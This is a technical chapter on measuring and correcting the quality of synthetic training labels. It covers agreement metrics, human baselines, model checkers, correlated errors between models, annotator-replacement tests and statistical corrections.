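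A simple measure of closeness is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|, where p(c) is the share of people who chose category c and q(c) is the probability the label assigns to c. It is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions identical. The distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.30 for label A and 0.15 for label B.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(c) log (p(c) / q(c)), which is the cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of people's answers. It is 0.31 for A and 0.05 for B. It heavily penalizes a label that almost rules out something people see, and it is infinite if the label gives zero probability to a category that anyone chose. It would therefore be infinite for many of the mixup labels in the pilot where people named the categories themselves. Total variation distance is still usable there and averages at least 0.38, the share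 of probability that people put on categories outside the blend.

A developer should calculate the distance for each example and then average the distances, because averaging the distributions first would let opposite errors cancel out. Even a perfect soft label will have a distance above zero because of sampling error in people's answers. For a true split of 60/40, the expected distance is about 0.12 with ten people per example and 0.06 with 50. A label that scores 0.12 against ten people may therefore be accurate. A developer can estimate this noise by randomly dividing the annotators for each example into two groups and measuring the distance between the groups' answers, although the smaller groups make the noise somewhat larger.

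### The human ceiling

Hard labels need a similar baseline because people make mistakes and disagree. This baseline, the human ceiling, is how much people agree with one another on the same examples.

If two annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 90% of the time with independent mistakes, they are both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. If synthetic labels also agree with one annotator 82% of the time, then under the same assumptions 10% of the labels are wrong, rather than 18%. This is the same error rate as a person's.

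If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, at least two of them are right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. The same labels therefore get a higher score when a developer compares them with the majority vote than with a single annotator.

| Accuracy of the labels | Match with one annotator | Match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 97.2% |
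| 90% | 82% | 87.8% |
| 80% | 74% | 78.3% |

Labels that are as accurate as a person will match the majority 87.8% of the time, while two people match each other only 82% of the time. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that the labels were better than a person's. A fair test compares the labels with individual people, or compares both the labels and each person with a majority of the other annotators.

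The word "ceiling" is also slightly misleading, since perfect labels would match one annotator 90% of the time, while two annotators agree with each other only 82% of the time.

People's mistakes often aren't independent. If a blurred image makes everyone choose the same wrong category, they will agree with one another and reject the correct label. If all the annotators make the same mistakes on 10% of examples, they agree with one another 100% of the time, but perfectly correct labels match theirs only 90% of the time. High agreement shows that people apply a category consistently, but they may be applying the wrong definition. For subjective categories, where people's judgement sets the standard, the ceiling on agreement also reflects real differences of opinion.

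### Two checks of synthetic labels

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes an early check that measured the labels and the people in the same way. The researchers used GPT-4 to make training data for a small model that would decide whether a document supports a claim. In one method, GPT-4 took each fact in a human-written claim, wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and turned the sentences into a document. Leaving out one sentence produced a second document that should no longer support the claim. In the other method, GPT-4 summarised a passage from a real document, and the program removed sentences from the passage one at a time and checked whether the rest still supported the summary.

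Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method without seeing the synthetic labels, then settled their disagreements to create reference labels. The synthetic labels were correct for 80% of the examples that started from claims and 78% of those that started from documents. The researchers' own initial labels were correct for 85% and 88% on average, respectively.

An error rate of about one in five therefore looks less bad next to people's rate of about one in seven. But the comparison is rough, because with 40 examples, each figure for the synthetic labels has a margin of error of about 12 points. It also favors the researchers, whose own first answers helped decide the reference labels.

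People's agreement with one another suggests that the two methods had somewhat different problems. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for the examples that started from claims and 0.70 for the others. Ambiguity is less likely to explain wrong labels in the second group, where people agreed more and the synthetic labels fell further behind them.

Many of the disputed examples had no obvious answer. One claim was that a woman had lived with and later married a man in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge. The document mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding. A reader could reasonably assume that they also married there, or could insist that the document doesn't state this.

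Despite these errors, the data was useful. The best small model averaged 74.7% on ten fact-checking tests, where chance is 50%, compared with 59.9% for the same model trained without the synthetic examples.

*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured agreement can depend on the number of categories. The paper's system, SYNTRA, generates training data for search models. It writes a query, retrieves documents and has a Qwen model label each one as a positive (relevant), a hard negative (plausible but not relevant) or an easy negative (clearly unrelated). Seven people labelled 150 query-document pairs, and the researchers compared the model's labels with the most common human label for each pair.

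| | Relevant or not | Three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the human vote | 91.3% | 68.7% |
| Cohen's kappa, model and human vote | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Fleiss' kappa among the seven people | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Part of the drop in agreement from 91.3% to 68.7% arises because agreement by chance is less likely with three categories than with two. The kappas imply chance agreement of about 36% with three categories and 69% with two. People also agreed with one another less when they had three categories, so the distinction between hard and easy negatives was difficult for them too. That distinction accounted for 34 of the model's 47 disagreements with the human vote.

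How much an error matters depends on how the labels are used in training. Calling an easy negative "hard" wastes a training example, but the search model still learns correctly that the document isn't relevant, whereas it learns something false when a relevant document is labelled a negative. Lyu and colleagues also looked separately at the 87 pairs that the model had labelled as positives or hard negatives, the two kinds kept for training, and found that 72 of the labels (83%) matched the human vote. That figure is more useful to a developer than either overall figure because it describes the data that the search model will mostly learn from.

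The model's kappas are higher than those among people, but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person. Its kappas measure agreement with a vote of seven people, which removes many individual mistakes, while Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among individuals.

### Fourteen studies with people and models as equals

Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with individual people. From each of the 14 studies, they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacked an opponent or whether a UN speech treated climate change as a security threat. They wrote the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled the texts without practising first or discussing difficult cases, so they had only the written instructions that the 13 models had.

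Agreement among the researchers varied widely, with an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive language in parliamentary speeches, where they agreed on only 53% of their paired judgements. The table divides the studies into two equal groups by the researchers' alpha. The second row omits Mistral 7B, the oldest model, because that model did worse than the others.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
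|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the researchers | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the researchers | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one researcher when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one researcher when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when all three researchers agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when the researchers are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

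The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the group of studies with lower human agreement, the models seem to have done better. But the researchers grouped the studies by the same human agreement scores that they then compared with the models' scores. Some studies were probably in the lower group because the three people happened to disagree unusually often on the sampled texts, which would make the models look better by comparison.

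The last four rows show how far the texts that divided the researchers also divided the models. When two researchers disagreed, the models matched the third only about two-thirds of the time, and guessing would match half the time. Disagreement among models is measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". It ranges from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly, and it was about three times as high for texts that divided the researchers as for the other texts.

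Experts also had difficulty agreeing. Five political scientists who worked on the relevant subjects labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time where the models agreed least.

The 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them. On these texts, agreement with the researchers averaged an alpha of 0.20 for the workers and 0.33 for the models, and the models agreed with the researchers more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. The workers' education, political knowledge and news reading didn't reliably predict how well they did once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of each task.

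### How a clearer codebook changes agreement

If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a study of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, which classified texts as mainly about an opponent's politics or mainly about military matters. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases.

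Alpha among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, but two small older models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them. The researchers had already seen the same texts, and one of them had written the new codebook, so familiarity could explain some of their improvement.

The crowd workers provide a better test because each saw only one version of the codebook, assigned at random. The new codebook clearly made the workers more consistent with each other, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the researchers also rose, from 60% to 66%, but this could have been chance.

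The content of the rules seems to matter more than other parts of the prompt. When the researchers added and removed parts of the prompts for seven open models, explicit classification rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points. Assigning the model a role added about 1 point, and asking it to reason step by step added less.

General features of the texts predicted disagreement poorly. The researchers tested six, including rare words, negation and hedging, but only length had a clear effect, and only for people. The difficulty often lay in applying a particular rule to a particular text. For instance, it could be unclear whether a speech about climate change threatening a nation's survival is about "security" if it never mentions conflict, or whether a politician's routine thanks to a colleague count as "emotive" language. A developer can find such cases only by reading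 the disputed examples alongside the codebook.

A rule can raise agreement while making the labels worse. If the rule for "toxic" were to look for any of ten swear words, annotators could agree perfectly, but the label would miss polite threats and include friendly banter that uses those words. Telling annotators to answer "no" whenever they are unsure has a similar effect. After changing a codebook, a developer should check both whether agreement went up and whether the new labels still fit the purpose of the data.

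### When people and models are both unreliable

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels to those of a capable model. But the coders were also the authors, who knew what they hoped to find. They had no practice with the codebooks, so a trained team might set a higher human ceiling. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which could have made them easier for models to follow.

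The researchers addressed some of these concerns with further checks. In three studies with comparable original labels, they disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another. They also repeated the comparison using detailed codebooks from three other projects, two of which had more than two categories. On a three-category task, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original annotators, who had 0.45 among themselves. On a task with 12 types of political violence, the two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the researchers reached only 0.46. The main result therefore isn't limited to yes-or-no questions, although weaker models did not always do as well.

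Models can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make different mistakes. GPT-5's ratings of Estonian texts were comparable to another annotator's on average, but they were consistently too high for news stories full of quotations. The 14 studies also used texts that people had written, so they are good evidence about labels that a model adds to existing text, but not about whether a model follows a request to write a toxic comment.

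Imamovic and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion from a harder task. They had 24 students label sentences from 22 TED talks, two per talk. The students first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation. If it did, they labelled it as affect (the speaker's feelings), judgement (of people's character or behaviour), appreciation (of things), or a combination. A trained linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and three models received similar instructions. The table shows alpha, averaged over the talks' 11 subject areas.

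| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The two students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models' labels for the three types of evaluation were closer to the linguist's than the students' labels were, but Imamovic and colleagues considered both the human and the model labels too unreliable for training a classifier.

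The two studies are compatible. In half of the political science tasks, alpha among people was below 0.4, so the human labels may not be reliable enough for training either. A model that matches the human ceiling agrees with people about as much as they agree with one another. If that ceiling is 0.2, a model's labels can match it and still be useless for teaching a category. A developer therefore needs both a comparison with people and a minimum level of agreement. The minimum should depend on how much harm a wrong label would do.

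The kinds of error also matter. The models found 84% to 90% of the sentences the linguist had labelled as affect but only 16% to 22% of those labelled as judgement, and they labelled many of the judgement sentences as affect. A classifier trained on their labels would learn this bias. The students' errors had more varied causes, including tiredness, limited English and different interpretations of the guidelines, which makes a single shared bias less likely.

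The study has its own limits. None of the students were native English speakers, and neither was the linguist whose labels served as the standard. The annotators practised for a semester, but they didn't discuss their disagreements in pairs after labelling. The guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied, and some of the low agreement came from that omission.

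### Sorting the disagreements

When a person rejects an intended label, the example may be wrong, the person may have made a mistake, the rule may be unclear, or people may genuinely disagree. All four lower the agreement rate in the same way. The following steps can separate them.

1. **Get more independent answers.** Ask at least two more people to label the example without seeing the intended label or the first answer. If they all choose the intended label, the first person probably made a mistake. One student in the TED study marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation, which the researchers attributed to tiredness or inattention. Asking the first person to label the example again, mixed in with others, can confirm such a slip.

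2. **Compare the shared answer with the codebook.** If everyone rejects the intended label and the codebook clearly supports them, the example is wrong. If the codebook clearly supports the label, the annotators may have misunderstood a technical category, such as a contract's effective date. For an everyday category like "toxic", unanimous rejection is a reason to question the codebook instead.

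3. **If people are split, ask what they based their answers on.** They should point to the relevant words or part of the image and to the rule they applied. In one long sentence from a TED talk, a speaker said that biologists were "furious" and that there was "absolutely no evidence" of life beyond Earth. One student labelled only the first part and the other only the second. Both answers were reasonable because the guidelines didn't make clear how to handle a sentence with two evaluations. This is an unclear rule.

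4. **Rewrite the rule and test it on new people.** The original annotators may agree after a discussion because they remember what they decided, even if the written rule is still unclear. New annotators have only the codebook. If they agree, the rule was the problem.

5. **If the split remains, ask the same people again later.** People who give the same opposing answers under a clear rule have a real difference of view. If they change their own answers, they are more likely to be unsure, perhaps because the example leaves out something they need to know. More context or a sharper image might then settle the question.

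This takes time, so a developer with many disagreements can sort a random sample of them. It also helps to put some of the matches through the same steps, without telling the reviewers which examples are matches, because a person and a generating process can agree on a wrong label, and a review of disagreements alone would miss it.

Some examples will remain ambiguous. Instead of forcing each one into a category, Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting all the ambiguous texts first as "no" and then as "yes" to find the lowest and highest possible totals. The same method works for the error rate of synthetic labels. Suppose people check 200 examples and reject 30 labels, for an agreement rate of 85%. Of those 30 labels, 12 are wrong and 6 were rejected by mistake. The other 12 are ambiguous, 8 because of an unclear rule and 4 because of real differences of view. If the 170 matches are correct,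 between 12 and 24 of the 200 labels are wrong, which is 6% to 12%. Treating too many examples as ambiguous only widens this range, but treating too few that way can make it misleadingly narrow.

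## Using a model as the checker

People can't read millions of synthetic examples, so developers often use a checker model to accept, reject or relabel them. The simplest checkers only discard examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a model wrote 31,777 question-and-answer pairs about German law, and a reviewing model compared each pair with its source statute and kept 23,905. The count shows how strict the reviewer was, but not whether it discarded the right pairs.

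Developers can test a checker by comparing its decisions with people's on a sample. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had a Nemotron model mark answers as right or wrong, producing about a million examples for training a smaller judge. Eleven people marked a random sample of the answers, and their 3,212 judgements matched the model's 97.5% of the time. But the model had a reference answer for every question, so it often only had to recognise that two answers were equivalent, such as "2.00" and "2$". Agreement is likely to be lower for a label such as "friendly" or "toxic", which has no reference answer.

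Comparing the checker with another model is a weaker test. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) used GLM-5.2 to filter training data and GPT-6 Sol to judge 100 of the same examples. The two models agreed on 91%. This shows that choosing one of these models over the other makes little difference to the filter, but both could be making the same mistakes.

### A filter tested against people

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) compares a filter's decisions with people's in enough detail to show what the filter gained and lost. Its data are for testing evaluators, the models that score how well customer-service agents behave, not for training models. But the filtering problem is the same, because each example has an intended label that may be wrong.

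The researchers combined 375 customer-service tasks with three criteria: friendliness, clarity and whether the agent solved the customer's problem. For each of the 1,125 combinations, a model wrote instructions meant to make the agent good, middling or bad on that criterion. A bad instruction for friendliness might tell the agent to be cold. A program picked two of the three levels and ran the agent once with each, while another model played the customer. The intended label marked the conversation with the higher level as better. This label can be wrong because agents follow such instructions unevenly, so a "middling" agent may be clearer than a "good" one.

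Two models then judged each pair, first Nemotron Lightning 3.5 and then gpt-oss-120b. Each received the two conversations in random order, without the instructions, and chose the better one. If either judge's choice differed from the intended label, the program dropped the pair and generated a new one, up to two more times. It generated 1,673 pairs and kept 1,000, for a total of $23.63.

To test the filter, six people in two groups of three labeled 150 of the unfiltered pairs, also without knowing the intended labels. Chang and colleagues report that the intended labels matched the group's majority for 73.3% of the 150 pairs and for 84.6% of the 104 that passed both judges.

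| | Pairs | Label matches the human majority | Label doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Removed by Nemotron | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Removed by gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 104 | 88 | 16 |

The filter removed 24 of the 40 pairs with wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 with correct labels. Nearly all the benefit came from Nemotron. Eight of the ten pairs that gpt-oss-120b removed had correct labels, so adding it hardly improved the data, although ten pairs are too few to be sure.

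There is little sign that the filter raised agreement by keeping only easy examples. On a scale from 0 to 2, people's average confidence was 1.49 for all 150 pairs and 1.51 for those the filter kept.

The human labels were an unreliable standard, since all three people agreed on only 77 of the 150 pairs and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35. Some of the "wrong" labels were therefore probably close calls. The annotators were also the researchers' colleagues and had experience with language-model agents, so ordinary customers might judge clarity and friendliness differently.

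The 84.6% also applies only to first attempts, because the researchers drew all 150 pairs from those. Of the 1,000 final pairs, 230 came from retries, which the program made only after the judges rejected a pair. On first attempts, the filter kept 80% of the right pairs and 40% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would keep 40% of a batch even if every label were wrong, but on the second retry it kept only 36%. The judges therefore probably treated these harder cases differently, and nobody knows how many of the 230 labels are right. If only half were, the figure for the whole dataset would be about 77%.

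Errors in the intended labels limit how well the data can be used to compare evaluators. The best of 25 evaluators, Claude Opus 5, matched 85.1% of the intended labels. If 15% of those labels are wrong, an evaluator that always agreed with the human majority would score about the same. A higher score might therefore mean that an evaluator makes the same mistakes as the labels.

### When agreement counts as correctness

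In PADMÉ, people checked pairs that the judges accepted as well as pairs they rejected. Many developers save effort by having people review only the examples that a checker rejects. They then count the other labels as correct because the checker accepted them, which makes the measured accuracy partly circular.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SynthAVE* with 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages, intended mainly as a test set. Each description comes with a claim, such as that the product's colour is silver, and a label stating whether the claim is correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the text. The researchers gave seven models three prompts each, making 21 checkers, and took a majority vote. The vote matched the intended label for 11,310 examples, which they accepted without human review. An expert decided the other 1,416.

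The expert found 946 wrong labels among the disputed examples. Across all 12,726 examples, that is an error rate of 7.4% (92.6% accuracy), but only if every label the panel accepted is right. The panel's reported 95.0% agreement with "expert" labels depends on the same assumption. For 89% of the examples, the "expert" label is the one the panel had accepted, so the panel would have scored 88.9% even if it had been wrong about every disputed example.

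Scarinci and colleagues recognised the problem and had an expert audit 400 of the accepted examples. In 100 of these, all 21 checkers had agreed, and the expert overturned none. The other 300 had split votes, and the expert overturned 12, or 4%. Split votes made up 59.2% of all accepted examples, so the estimated error rate among accepted labels is 0.592 × 4% = 2.37%. The researchers then combined this with the disputed examples, of which 66.8% had wrong labels:

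0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

The original labels were therefore about 90.5% accurate, two points lower than the circular figure. The same correction would lower the panel's 95.0% to about 92.9%. The expert's decisions on the disputed examples left only the errors among the accepted ones, so the released labels were 97.9% accurate.

That estimate assumes that unanimous votes are never wrong. But finding no errors in 100 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, which would lower the accuracy of the released labels to 96.8%. The estimate also assumes that the expert settled every dispute correctly. A second annotator, who relabelled the 400 audited examples without seeing earlier answers, agreed with the first on 395. But both were researchers on the project and may interpret the categories the same way.

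The disputed examples also show the risk of letting a checker replace labels. The published counts imply that the panel was right in 786 of the 1,416 disputes, the original label was right in 470, and neither was right in 160. Automatic relabelling would have corrected 786 labels but made 470 correct ones wrong.

### Errors that generator and checker share

If the generator and the checker both interpret "crane" as the machine when the bird is meant, the checker will approve every wrong picture. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was larger between more accurate models,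 so using better models doesn't remove the problem.

Kim and colleagues also had each model grade other models' answers against its own. Under this method, a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. Graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

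p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, about five times as many. The figure can't exceed 5%, because the second model rejects the other 95%.

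Developers often choose a checker from a different model family to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, mostly because some models were more accurate than others. A checker's accuracy on the task therefore matters more than its family.

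*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from a related generator, and more strongly when the relation is closer. The average bias score was 19.3% when the generator was derived from the judge, 8.9% when both belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they came from different series. In PADMÉ, both judges were also among the models that had played the agent, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the instructions. If its standard of clarity is unusual, that standard could have shaped the conversations and then led it to approve them.

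Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of k checkers have an average correlation of ρ, the checkers are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The 21 checkers in SynthAVE were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

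Models can be wrong even when they all agree. All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer for 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right about 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have all been wrong together. A third of the items came from the ones people disagreed about most, which probably made shared errors more common. SynthAVE's audit found no errors among unanimous votes, perhaps because a product text usually either states the colour or leaves it out. The reliability of a unanimous vote depends on the task, so every human audit should include some unanimously accepted examples.

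Using a different kind of model as the checker may not make the check independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for such decisions and found the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. The researchers suggest several causes, including overly literal reading and unwritten conventions that human raters follow. If those conventions are the cause, adding them to the codebook could help.

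Developers can find some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues put two opposite claims to each model separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. A developer could similarly ask whether a comment is toxic and, separately, whether it is harmless. The method misses consistent misunderstandings. A checker that takes "crane" to mean the machine will always accept the machine and reject the bird, so its answers won't contradict each other.

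### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Before relying on a checker, a developer can test whether it does as well as one more human annotator. The fair comparison is with individual people, as in the 14 political science studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated. Two statistical tests turn this comparison into a yes-or-no decision.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each annotator in turn:

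1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples.
2. The developer leaves out one person. For each example, the developer counts how many of the remaining people gave the same answer as the model, and how many gave the same answer as the person left out.
3. The developer calculates the share of examples on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
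4. A statistical test shows whether the model's share is reliably higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels. The researchers used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The developer repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

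Suppose that on 100 comments the model does better than one annotator on 12, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on 82% of the comments, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 88%. The gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. The model passes if the developer allows a gap of up to 20 points, but fails if the limit is 10, because 100 comments are too few to show that the true gap is below 10.

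Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some style of prompt. Results could differ between labels in the same dataset. When labelling images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a developer should test each label separately.

The basic version of the test is also too easy to pass when one answer is very common. If people accept 95% of examples, a checker that accepts everything will match the other annotators about as often as a person does, even though it never finds an error. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for such cases.

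In their test, the same people normally have to label every example. That is impractical for large crowds, in which each person may answer only a few questions. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement by swapping single answers instead of whole annotators:

1. The developer collects at least three human answers for each of about 100 examples. Different people can answer different examples.
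2. A program draws a random set of these examples, with repeats allowed, and three human answers for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these answers.
3. The program replaces one of the three answers to each example with the model's answer and calculates alpha again.
4. The allowed loss is 0.1 × (1 − alpha), using the alpha from the human answers. If that alpha is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed answers need an alpha above 0.56.
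5. The program repeats the draw many times, 300 in the researchers' experiments. The model passes if the loss stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the draws.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or 35%. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure is biased upward, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck.

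Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness or hate speech. The original image labels in CIFAR-10H provide a separate standard for checking the test, and the results there suggest that it makes sensible decisions. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

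Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other, because the allowance grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

Passing also doesn't show that a model agrees with every group of people. The human answer that the model replaces comes from the whole pool, so a model that follows the largest group can pass while contradicting a smaller one. Calderon and colleagues, who designed the earlier test, prove that the ideal model under it always gives the majority's answer, which also erases the spread of opinion.

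Omar and colleagues found an example in DICES-350, a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot conversations are safe. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed the test when it drew on all annotators. The researchers then ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, so their overall passes are no evidence that they agree with that group. These failures don't prove disagreement, though, since fewer answers make the test harder to pass.

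### Correcting a checker's total with a small human sample

Even a checker that is too lenient can help to estimate how many labels people would accept, provided that people also judge a random sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It measures the checker's bias on the sample and subtracts it from the checker's result on the full dataset:

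estimate = checker's rate on all the data + (people's rate on the sample − checker's rate on the sample)

Suppose a checker accepts 92% of a large dataset. On 200 examples drawn at random, it accepts 91% and people accept 85%. The checker is 6 points too lenient on this sample, so the estimated share of the dataset that people would accept is 92% + (85% − 91%) = 86%. Adjusting the human figure gives the same result. The checker accepted 91% of the sample and 92% of the dataset, so the sample seems slightly worse, and the 85% goes up by a point.

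How much the checker improves precision depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual examples. Suppose that in the sample people reject 16 examples that the checker accepts, and accept 4 that it rejects. The margin of error is then about 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the 200 human judgements alone. Collecting about 65 more human judgements would improve precision by the same amount.

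If the disagreements were 21 and 9 instead, the estimate would still be 86%, but the margin would grow to 5.3 points, which is wider than without the checker. A developer can avoid this by giving the checker less weight. The estimate becomes 85% + w × (92% − 91%), where w is 1 for the full correction and 0 for ignoring the checker. The developer can use the sample to find the weight that gives the smallest margin, which is about 0.7 with 16 and 4 disagreements.

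Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. If a checker is no better than the generator, a task that needs 400 human judgements without the correction would still need at least 200 with it.

The sample has to come from the data that will be used. For PADMÉ, a correction measured on first attempts wouldn't be valid for the retries.

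### Finding doubtful examples from training behaviour

An estimate of 86% doesn't show which examples make up the other 14%. A network's behaviour during training can help identify them, because a label that conflicts with the labels of similar examples is harder to learn.

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) applied this idea to generated text. After each stage of training, they recorded the probability a network assigned to each example's intended label. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, its variability is their standard deviation, and its correctness is the share of stages at which the label the network rated most probable was the intended one.

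Suppose the probabilities for one example are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Its confidence is 0.10 and its variability is 0.05, so it is "hard", and its label may well be wrong. Another example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, has a confidence of 0.60 and a variability of 0.23. Its high variability makes it "ambiguous", and such examples tend to lie near the boundary between categories. "Easy" examples have high confidence and low variability.

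Lago and colleagues trained networks on selected thirds of each dataset. Among the generated texts, the third with the highest correctness tended to give the best results, and the hardest examples generally gave worse ones. For sentiment labels on a five-step scale, training on all the text from Gemma 3 12B gave 38.3% accuracy, and training on the third with the highest correctness gave 42.4%. Selecting by confidence gave 19.9%, about as good as guessing. Easy examples written by people remained useful for training, so a selection rule that works for human data may fail for synthetic data.

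The researchers didn't have people check the labels, so these results don't show how many hard examples were wrong. An unusual but correct example, such as a penguin labelled "bird", can also be hard to learn. Discarding every hard example would therefore narrow the category, so it is safer to have people check them. Using more than one network also helps, because changing the network shifted the scores of synthetic examples more systematically than those of human-written ones.

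This method misses consistent mistakes, as does a checker that shares the generator's errors. If every picture labelled "crane" shows the machine instead of the bird, a network learns the label quickly and the examples look "easy".

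## Correcting the data and training on it, once and repeatedly

When people reject too many labels in a sample, a developer can relabel examples, soften their labels, discard them, generate new ones or add data from people. The best choice depends on why the labels failed, and higher agreement doesn't always produce a better model. The choice matters more when one model's output trains the next, because a small bias in what people accept can grow with every round.

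### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Main cost | Failure it suits | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Human judgements on each doubtful example | The example is usable but belongs in another category | The same examples with their old labels |
| Soften | Several judgements per example | Informed people remain divided | Labels softened by the same amount without human answers |
| Discard | Lost data, including some correct examples | The example is unrecognisable or fits no category | Random removal of the same number of examples |
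| Regenerate | New examples and a new check | The prompt was ambiguous, or the batch lacks unusual cases | The same number of new examples from the old prompt |
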